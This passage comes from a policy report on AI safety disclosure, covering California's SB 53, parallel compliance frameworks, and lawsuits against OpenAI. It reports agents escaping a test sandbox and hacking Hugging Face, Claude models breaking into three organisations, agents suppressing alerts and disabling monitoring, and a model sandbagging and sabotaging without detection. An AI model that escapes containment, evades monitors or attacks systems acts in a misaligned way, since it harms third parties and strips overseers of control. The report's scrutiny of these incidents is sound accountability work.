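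Kolt and colleagues asked for something similar in 2024. They wanted reports to help governments and other developers decide what to do, and suggested including, among other things, near misses and cases where a company's own safety procedures failed or weren't used. A system card could apply the same idea to the release decision by stating in advance which results would block a launch, then recording which versions of the model failed.

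### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*. In three and a half years there, he led the safety reports for twelve launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough". He blamed OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule. A week later, he told Simon (2026) that the "culture is broken" (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

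Robinson argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026) and that errors do more damage as models become more capable. His example was OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He thought AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He also described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices, which makes them sound like the well-meaning staff in Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling.

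Few people knew better than Robinson how OpenAI's safety reports related to its everyday work. Still, he is one departing employee who could be wrong about the company, and readers can't check most of what he saw. If he is right, a company can publish a detailed and accurate card for each launch and still move too fast to be safe.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

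That same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. This answers Robinson better than anything in the spokesperson's statement, because the tests evidently changed what OpenAI did. Companies write system cards for the models they release, so readers see the results that a company was willing to launch with and seldom learn which results stopped a launch.

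## California's SB 53 and the separate compliance frameworks

Before 2026, an American developer that ignored its own safety framework risked little more than bad publicity. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, lets the state fine large developers for this, although each developer still decides what to promise in its framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a second framework to satisfy the law. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks these policies, has accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times this year.

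### What a large developer has to do

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The text of the Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), gives these large developers four documents to produce:

| Document | What it covers | When | Who sees it |
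|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | The company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights | Reviewed every year; material changes published with reasons within 30 days | The public |
| Release report | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators | By the day of release | The public |
| Internal-use summary | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
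| Incident report | Each "critical safety incident" | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same office, or another authority in urgent cases |

A system card can serve as the release report. Large developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks, unless those statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

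The Act goes beyond disclosure because a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" its framework as well as publish it. But the framework only has to describe how the company "approaches" each subject. Suppose one company promises 30 days of testing before every release and another promises "appropriate" testing. The first would break the law by stopping after 25 days, but if the second stopped after two, a prosecutor would have to prove that two days was inappropriate.

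A developer can also change its own rules. It must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days, but the Act sets no waiting period before the new rule applies. A developer could apparently relax a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish the change weeks later.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI system could therefore break into another company's computers without its developer having to report it to California.

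The Act is stronger on whistleblowers. Employees who manage these risks can report a violation to the state's attorney general, and large developers must let them report anonymously within the company and update them monthly on any investigation. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

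Legislators had passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, by the senator who wrote SB 53, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits, the ability to shut a model down completely, and incident reports within 72 hours. SB 53 has none of these requirements. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework*, legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require developers to hire outside evaluators, then removed the requirement.

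### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, was narrowed in a similar way. The version awaiting the governor's signature in autumn 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Kodama and Chen describe the law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December as quite similar to California's, though stricter on incident deadlines and detail. The original bill also required the use of outside evaluators, but that requirement met fierce opposition and is not in the signed text. CSIS also notes that RAISE has no whistleblower protections, so employees who might reveal false disclosures will have less protection under New York's law than under California's.

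The EU's Code of Practice also leaves each company to write its own framework, but it specifies much more of the content. Signatories must assess harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They must also bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with an earlier one, and the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with the model before release. Its incident rules are broader too. A developer has five days to report stolen model weights, even if no one has been hurt, and two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure. Companies can decline to sign, as Meta did, but they must then show the European Commission in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

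Illinois has since approved a law that does require outside evaluations. The federal government could still override all the state laws, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress replace burdensome ones with a light national standard.

### Two rulebooks at each company

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026. Both companies kept their older policies, which are now officially separate from their compliance frameworks.

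| Rulebook | Legal status | Risks covered | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Maintain named protections against weapons misuse; publish risk reports |
| Anthropic: Frontier Compliance Framework | Binding in California | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control | Assess models against risk tiers; general approach to safeguards, security and incidents |
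| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Voluntary, now that the company has a separate legal framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Specific safeguards once a model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability |
| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | Binding in California; also a summary for the EU | Cyberattacks; the same four kinds of weapon; manipulation; loss of control | "Appropriate" safeguards; no release while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels" |

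At both companies, the voluntary document links particular dangers to particular safeguards more closely than the legal framework does. Gallagher calls Anthropic's legal framework "significantly thinner" than its voluntary one because it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher works for the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* fits the same description. It defines three tiers of danger each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and gives examples, but it doesn't list what OpenAI must do when a model moves up a tier. It also states that OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts.

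OpenAI's legal framework has one firm-sounding rule, that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. Anthropic's voluntary policy has had no rule that broad since February. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable and weighs "the totality of available evidence", so proving a violation would be very hard.

A company that expects fines has an obvious reason to write this way, and the misreporting condition predicts that it will. Companies also have more innocent reasons for keeping two documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers on the scale of human extinction or the destabilisation of the world, while SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic says it wants to keep its policy focused on the gravest dangers and handle legal definitions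 elsewhere. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. If every sentence of these policies could lead to a fine, the companies' lawyers would probably remove the most ambitious ones.

But a promise outside the legal framework is also easier to withdraw. When Anthropic introduced its compliance framework, it wrote that SB 53 ensures that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". That remark was about transparency practices, which Anthropic has kept up. The law didn't protect Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally, the most demanding commitment in the industry, and the company openly dropped it two months after introducing the framework.

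SB 53 can still apply to the voluntary policies because it bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in. Anthropic probably wouldn't violate the Act just by failing to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it could by falsely claiming to have followed it.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The company had no separate compliance framework yet, so the Midas Project based its complaint on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to the complaint, the model's "High" rating for cyber capability required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and OpenAI had not put them in place.

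OpenAI argued, as in its system card, that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were only for models that also had *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently over long periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said that its tests had found no such autonomy and that internal experts agreed. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI should have either followed its plan or changed it before the release.

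OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) contains evidence for both sides. It reports no sign that the model tended to sabotage research or copy itself out of OpenAI's systems, and describes monitoring of all internal use of the coding tool in its standard setup. But the monitoring checked the model's work only afterwards, and OpenAI acknowledged that it didn't prevent harm in the way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which the company shows that its protections are sufficient.

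OpenAI also treated two uncertain results in opposite ways. It couldn't be sure that the model had reached the High level for cyberattacks but assumed, as a precaution, that it had. For long-range autonomy, it had no robust test, so it relied on substitute tests and concluded that the model lacked the ability. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that a US government team saw the model still finding new results after "tens of hours" of work on difficult cyber tasks. That makes OpenAI's conclusion about autonomy less convincing, though it doesn't prove that the model could plan and carry out sabotage alone.

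The ambiguity may also be a weaker legal defence than it looks. SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not the separate duty to comply with the framework, so an honest misreading could still be a violation, though perhaps one with a small fine. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by amending the framework before the release and publishing its reasons. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the episode "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company that breaks a rule it could have lawfully changed was probably careless or believed it had complied.

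In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguards. By September, OpenAI was applying much stricter safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the Preparedness Framework "requires safeguards even for internal deployment" of that model because of its cyber capability and autonomy. OpenAI now monitors all of the model's tool use, and the system alerts staff who can stop it. The company attributes the monitoring to an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, so the incident seems to have influenced OpenAI more than the watchdog's complaint did.

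### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's second complaint concerns the new legal framework. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not published a risk tier for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra in any of the framework's four categories. OpenAI said that it was "confident" in its compliance, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the new framework explained how its practices matched the legal requirements. OpenAI revised the Astra card later that month, but the changes it listed there didn't include tiers.

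In its framework, OpenAI says it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It defines no tiers for manipulation and calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory". Forlini overstates these commitments by saying that OpenAI promises to assign each new model a tier in every category, with set safeguards for each tier.

The complaint still has some merit. Under the same framework, OpenAI reviews the tiers in each category when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and SB 53 requires the release report to summarise the results of assessments made under the framework. If OpenAI assigned tiers, it should presumably have published them. If it assigned none, it would have to explain why tiers weren't appropriate or practicable for the most capable model it had broadly released.

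For cyberattacks, the omission is mostly a missing label. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" under its Preparedness Framework, which means that with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. That description closely matches Tier 3 in the legal framework, so a reader can work out the tier.

Loss of control is different, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it. A model reaches Tier 2 if, among other things, it can "reliably evade detection", including by monitors that read its reasoning. The Astra card reports that when testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught and could "sometimes" carry out sabotage undetected. To assign a tier, OpenAI would have had to decide whether this counts as reliable evasion. The card describes the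 findings in some detail but doesn't include that judgement, which the framework seems to call for.

### How much a $1 million fine costs

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. The most recent revenue figure in Gallagher's account is Anthropic's, which was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in spring 2026. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the company was taking in about $38,000 a minute, and the maximum fine was worth

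$1,000,000 ÷ $38,000 ≈ 26 minutes of revenue

If revenue has doubled since then, the answer is 13 minutes. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, which only just qualifies as large, it would be about 17.5 hours.

Under the vetoed SB 1047, a first violation could have brought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a hypothetical model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximum would have been $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's limit.

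The 26-minute figure leaves out some factors that make the law weaker and others that make it stronger. The $1 million is a maximum, which the court adjusts to the severity of the violation, and only the attorney general can sue. But a company can commit many violations, and the Act doesn't explain how to count them. Four missing risk tiers on one system card might be one violation or four. Revenue is also the wrong comparison for deterrence, because the misreporting condition depends on the size of the penalty relative to the gain from breaking the rule. A small fine may therefore deter a company from a violation that gains it almost nothing, such as skipping a form.

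The largest omission is damage to the company's reputation, which an official finding may hurt more than a watchdog's accusation would. An investigation could also expose internal documents. For a company of this size, almost all of the deterrent has to come from these two effects.

### Whether the law has adopted the industry's yardstick

Edelman and colleagues' study of American employment cases offers a way to test whether SB 53 is turning companies' habits into the legal standard. They distinguished three steps, in which judges first mentioned an employer's grievance procedure, then treated it as relevant to whether the employer had discriminated, and finally deferred to it.

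California has taken the first two steps. In the Act's findings, legislators wrote that the major developers had already established safety frameworks "as an industry best practice". They made these frameworks compulsory, required companies to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and accepted system cards as release reports. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would formalise what it and many other developers already did. CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and the ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law.

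The Act doesn't take the third step, which would be to treat a framework as proof that a company is careful. It penalises a company for failing to follow its framework, whereas the employers in Edelman's cases benefited from merely having a procedure. The Act also states that its duties add to those under other laws, so following a framework gives a developer no immunity if its model injures someone.

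Courts could still defer to developers, especially on matters that nobody can observe, where Edelman and colleagues found deference most common. Whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy is one such question, and OpenAI relied partly on its own experts' opinion to answer it. A judge without technical staff might well accept that opinion. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may give an early indication of how much weight courts place on what a developer publishes about safety.

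### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City already has a law that relies on companies to publish evidence about their own algorithms. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates have had to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, post the results and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for these documents. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices.

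The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that posts nothing may have no such tool, may have interpreted the definition in its own favour, or may be ignoring the law. Nearly all the posted audits showed results that passed a common rule-of-thumb test for discrimination, possibly because employers with worse results kept them private.

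The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. City officials had checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same 32. The city mostly waited for complaints, though rejected applicants are unlikely to complain about an algorithm that nobody has disclosed, and it received two in two years.

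SB 53 should do better on basic publication, because it covers a handful of famous companies, mostly identified by computing power and revenue, and journalists and watchdogs read their system cards within days. But the documents may still not show whether a company complied. OpenAI promised tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", so a missing tier doesn't prove a violation, just as a missing audit didn't in New York. California will also depend heavily on complaints, because SB 53 doesn't set up a team of inspectors to check whether companies follow their frameworks.

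### The case for letting companies write the rules

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws later. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, they argue that AI changes so quickly that acting too early "risks entrenching ineffective policies", while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies hold most of the expertise, so they design the safeguards and disclose what they find, and public bodies check their claims.

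According to Gallagher, Dean Ball similarly considers it arguably a strength that SB 53 prescribes so little, because the technology is moving too fast for policymakers to identify the best standards. Ball, a policy analyst, advised on the Carnegie report and has since joined OpenAI.

The history of the voluntary frameworks supports this argument. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold safety buffer that nobody knew how to measure, and xAI chose an honesty test that critics thought had little to do with catastrophe. If legislators had copied either into a statute in 2023 or 2025, companies might still be spending their safety budgets on it. The first auditing standard under Sarbanes-Oxley had a similar problem, and replacing it took three years. Legislators evidently worried about the fixed numbers in SB 53 too, since the Act requires a state department to review every year whether definitions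 such as the 10²⁶ threshold still make sense.

But leaving the rules to companies can entrench bad practice too. If judges and other states come to regard today's frameworks as the normal standard of care, vague wording will be as hard to remove as a badly chosen test. Gallagher points to accounting as a middle way. An expert nonprofit writes the accounting standards for American companies, and the SEC supervises it. Under a similar arrangement for AI, experts could revise the rules without waiting for legislators, and no company would write the rules that apply to it.

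The Carnegie argument also depends on verification, the less developed half of the law. Ziosi and colleagues themselves write that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Starting January 1, 2027, the state must publish anonymised summaries of incident and whistleblower reports. The summaries could show whether companies are telling California anything they haven't told the public.

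## Lawsuits that treat published safety claims as evidence

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over an attack that the company's AI agents carried out in July. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models, and relies partly on OpenAI's published statements about its precautions. Such a suit doesn't require a special AI law, because older laws against deceiving the public apply to false claims about safety. Suits like this could push developers to follow the precautions they publish, or to publish less about them.

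### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased one. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test. The models ran as agents in a *sandbox*, a test environment meant to keep them away from real systems. Hundreds of agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

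The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the breach first, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own models were responsible. According to KQED, SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, presumably because nobody died or was injured.

### What the state alleges

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes several assurances that the state considers misleading. OpenAI allegedly told the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to hold them. The state says it also described its experimental tests as strictly controlled and constantly overseen. The opening pages paraphrase these assurances, but the exact wording will matter in court, because a judge might dismiss "robust monitoring"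 as ordinary boasting but not a statement that somebody watches every test.

The state also accuses OpenAI, in effect, of decoupling. It alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. Breaking an internal policy usually isn't illegal in itself. But if a company tells the public that it takes certain precautions and its staff skip them, the policy helps prove that the public statement was false.

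No court had ruled on any of this by November 17, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). The two sides agree on more of the facts than their statements suggest:

| Subject | OpenAI's account | The state's allegation |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | Its agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face | The attack was "entirely foreseeable" |
| Safeguards | It had reduced them on purpose for the test | It tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight |
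| Detection | It learned of the attack from Hugging Face | It had ignored or missed earlier signs that agents were escaping |
| Other incidents | Most were of low severity, with little or no impact | OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and there may be more cases |
| The investigation | It has been transparent and responsive | It supplied mostly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages |

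OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". Anthropic, Meta and Google have acknowledged similar attacks by their models. This may help OpenAI show that its testing was no more careless than anyone else's, but it doesn't answer the charge of deception, because a company can still describe a common problem falsely. A court that excused the testing on these grounds would also be adopting the industry's habits as the legal standard, much as Edelman and colleagues found courts doing in employment law.

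Some of the state's best evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. Boone reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta cited OpenAI's October announcement that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited a research report, published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Similarly, when companies admitted to weak accounting controls, their admissions gave regulators and plaintiffs a starting point. But keeping quiet didn't protect OpenAI either, since the state also accuses it of withholding information about other incidents.

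### Why the state used older laws

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on stopping public nuisances. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) describes the same two grounds. The title page doesn't cite SB 53, so the suit isn't a direct test of the Midas Project's accusations that OpenAI broke that law. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

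The older laws have practical advantages. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements to the public on any subject, whereas SB 53's ban is much narrower. The maximum penalty under the older law is just $2,500 per violation, but violations can add up quickly. In 2020 a California judge ruled that Johnson & Johnson had marketed pelvic mesh implants deceptively. The judge counted 275,195 violations of this law and a related one, and charged $1,250 for each:

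275,195 × $1,250 ≈ $344 million

An appeals court later reduced the total to about $302 million. Nobody knows how a court would count violations when the misleading statement is in a system card, but SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation wouldn't apply.

The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it objects to. In the misreporting condition, a company that is caught would then lose its gain *g* as well as paying the fine *F* and suffering the damage to its reputation *R*. Misreporting would pay only if

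*g* > *p*(*g* + *F* + *R*)

In the invented example of a company that lies about a failed safety test, the company gained $20 million by lying and lost $51 million to the fine and reputational damage when it was caught. If a company in that position keeps the gain, lying stops being profitable once the chance of detection reaches 20 ÷ 51, or about 39%. If it must also repay the gain, the threshold falls to 20 ÷ 71, or about 28%. The lower figure assumes that a court can work out what the company gained, which is difficult when the gain is a few weeks' lead over a rival.

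The nuisance claim uses OpenAI's publications as evidence that the company knew about a danger. Such knowledge matters because in 2017 a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. The California Attorney General points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. An honest warning in a system card can therefore help the case against the company, as can a false assurance that misleads people about a danger.

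### Suits by other states and the federal inquiry

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. According to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026), the complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental-control page. In it, the state's Attorney General claims "personal knowledge" of the defendants' public statements, but only "information and belief" about everything else. This is standard legal language, but it helps explain why published claims attract prosecutors. Anyone can read a company's safety page, but finding out what happens inside the company may take months of subpoenas.

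By mid-November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. Boone reports that the states allege the chatbot harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. They also allege that it deceives users by pretending to be compassionate. OpenAI said in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. Because these suits concern everyday harm to users, they may influence what companies write about child safety and self-harm more than what they write about weapons or loss of control.

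Private groups have gone to court too. In September a legal nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, arguing that the company had known its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI called that suit completely without merit. Four other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on November 12. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), uses one of the laws that California invoked four days later. Under that law, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property, which the attorney general doesn't have to do.

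The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer-protection law, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Brinsa, a consultant drawing on reports by CBS News and the New York Post, writes that the inquiry began in the summer, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC hasn't said which products it is examining or whether it suspects deception, unfair practices or both. The day before the FTC confirmed the investigation, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House promising to police themselves.

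Under the FTC's rules, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. A company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. This second requirement could matter a great deal for AI safety, because a company may sincerely believe its sandbox is secure without having checked.

This year, Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines connected, and the models broke into three organisations' systems. The earliest incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its own records. Brinsa points out that a sales presentation promising customers "contained" agents might be advertising, though an instruction to a model isn't. The episode also shows one company's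 disclosure improving another's without a court order.

### Why vague promises are safer in court

A company that may have to hand over its internal records has a strong reason to keep its public promises, because a subpoena can reveal a skipped test that no outsider would otherwise have noticed. But its lawyers can protect it more easily by removing those promises.

American courts encourage companies to keep their claims vague by treating general, upbeat statements as *puffery*, talk so loose that no reasonable person would rely on it. *Singh v. Cigna*, a 2019 ruling by the federal appeals court in New York, is an example. Cigna, a health insurer, had told investors that it had established policies and procedures to comply with applicable rules, and it had published a code of ethics that stressed integrity. In 2016 the government barred Cigna from enrolling new customers in some of its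 Medicare plans because of serious compliance failures, and its share price fell. Investors sued, but the court upheld the dismissal of their case. It considered the statements too generic to rely on, and noted that Cigna had also warned how complicated the rules were.

The same court had ruled the other way in 2014, in *Meyer v. JinkoSolar*. JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels, had told investors about its pollution-control equipment and the environmental teams it kept on duty around the clock. Investors alleged that the equipment was already failing to prevent serious pollution. The court let the case go ahead because such a detailed description could lead an investor to believe the precautions were working. In *Singh*, the judges distinguished the two cases by how detailed JinkoSolar's description had been.

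OpenAI's statement that it monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use resembles JinkoSolar's description of its environmental teams, while its promise of "appropriate" safeguards is closer to what Cigna wrote. The monitoring statement is much more useful to readers but also much riskier for OpenAI, which is a problem for anyone who wants informative safety reports.

Companies can't be as vague as they might like. Investors brought both cases under securities law, and a court applying California's consumer law may be less forgiving. SB 53 and the EU's code also require developers to address particular subjects, and business customers often want specific answers before they buy. But SB 53 doesn't require much precision, so a careful lawyer can still keep much of the wording vague.

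It is too early to tell how AI companies will respond to these suits. The most obvious cases of companies becoming less precise came before California sued. OpenAI published its loosely worded legal framework in May, and xAI dropped its numerical honesty limit in June. Neither change shows how the later suits affected companies, but both fit the prediction that companies facing fines will write promises they can't easily break. Anthropic's share filing, however, became more precise.

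### What Anthropic's stock market listing adds

While Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, it replaced a warning about a possible acceleration in AI research with a statement that it had met its own threshold. Securities law encourages such corrections, because investors can sue over a half-truth.

Anthropic's shares have traded since November 19, and its legal exposure now depends on where it makes a safety statement:

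| Where the statement appears | When investors can sue over a false statement that matters to them | Do the chief executive and finance chief certify it under Sarbanes-Oxley? |
|---|---|---|
| The filing for the share sale | Even if Anthropic made an honest mistake | No, though they sign the filing |
| Quarterly and annual reports | If Anthropic knew it was false or was reckless | Yes |
| System cards, risk reports and the Responsible Scaling Policy | If Anthropic knew it was false or was reckless | No, unless Anthropic repeats it in a quarterly or annual report |

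The filing carries the strictest liability. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company can't. This could matter for an honest but mistaken safety judgement.

Anthropic's declaration was partly a prediction. Congress gave listed companies some protection when their predictions turn out wrong, but excluded predictions made in an initial public offering. In its 2015 *Omnicare* decision, the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion in the filing for a share offering can be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. Investors could therefore ask what evidence Anthropic had for its prediction. They would have little reason to complain that Anthropic admitted to an acceleration too early, but they might be more interested in a later claim that AI research had slowed down.

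System cards are less exposed to such lawsuits, but they aren't exempt. After Russian hackers compromised software made by SolarWinds, the SEC sued the company, partly over a security statement on its website. The statement, written for customers, described the company's passwords and access controls in some detail. In 2024 a federal judge allowed the fraud claim about that statement to proceed but dismissed claims about vaguer press releases and blog posts. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, before any finding of fraud. A system card that describes particular tests and safeguards looks more like the security statement than the blog posts.

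Publishing nothing carries even less legal risk. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that investors can't sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule unless it makes something the company said misleading. A developer that reports nine of ten safety tests and hides the failed one may therefore face a claim that a developer with no system card would avoid. SB 53 partly reduces this advantage by requiring developers to publish a report with each new frontier model.

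Securities law also protects investors, whose interests only partly overlap with the public's. A badly run test of whether a model can help make biological weapons could endanger many people for years without affecting the developer's share price. Investors would have a case only once the truth came out and cost them money, which might be after a disaster.

The officers' certificates cover slightly more than the text of the annual report. The officers must also certify that they have evaluated the procedures for bringing important information to their attention, which could include news of a serious safety incident. But in the SolarWinds case, the judge rejected the SEC's argument that weak cybersecurity was a failure of internal accounting controls. If other courts agree, an auditor could find Anthropic's controls effective without looking at how it tests its models.

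## Outside reviewers of company risk reports

METR has been the main outside reviewer of Anthropic's risk reports. Twice this year it agreed with Anthropic that a risk was low but found serious faults in Anthropic's evidence or wording. An outside reviewer with good access can evidently learn a lot, but the public may learn much less because the company still controls part of what the reviewer can publish.

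### Procedure, conclusion and standard

A reviewer can check whether a company followed its procedure, whether its conclusion about the risk is sound, or whether the standard it applied is good enough. These checks can give different answers. For example, a reviewer who checked only procedure would have caught xAI's breach of its old honesty limit but would have approved a model that lied on 49% of the test questions.

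| What the reviewer checks | Typical question | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Did the company run the tests it promised, when it promised? | The framework and the company's records |
| Conclusion | Does the evidence show that the risk is as low as the company believes? | Test results, access to staff or models, technical expertise |
| Standard | Would a company that followed this framework be safe enough? | A view on how much risk is acceptable |

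Procedure is the easiest to check, and a clean result there is easy to mistake for approval of everything else.

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how a conclusion can be right but poorly supported. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and poorly framed, that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

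METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had judged by the report's evidence alone. It agreed because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. A company that reaches the right answer by a weak method may reach the wrong one about a more capable model.

### The October 2026 access agreement

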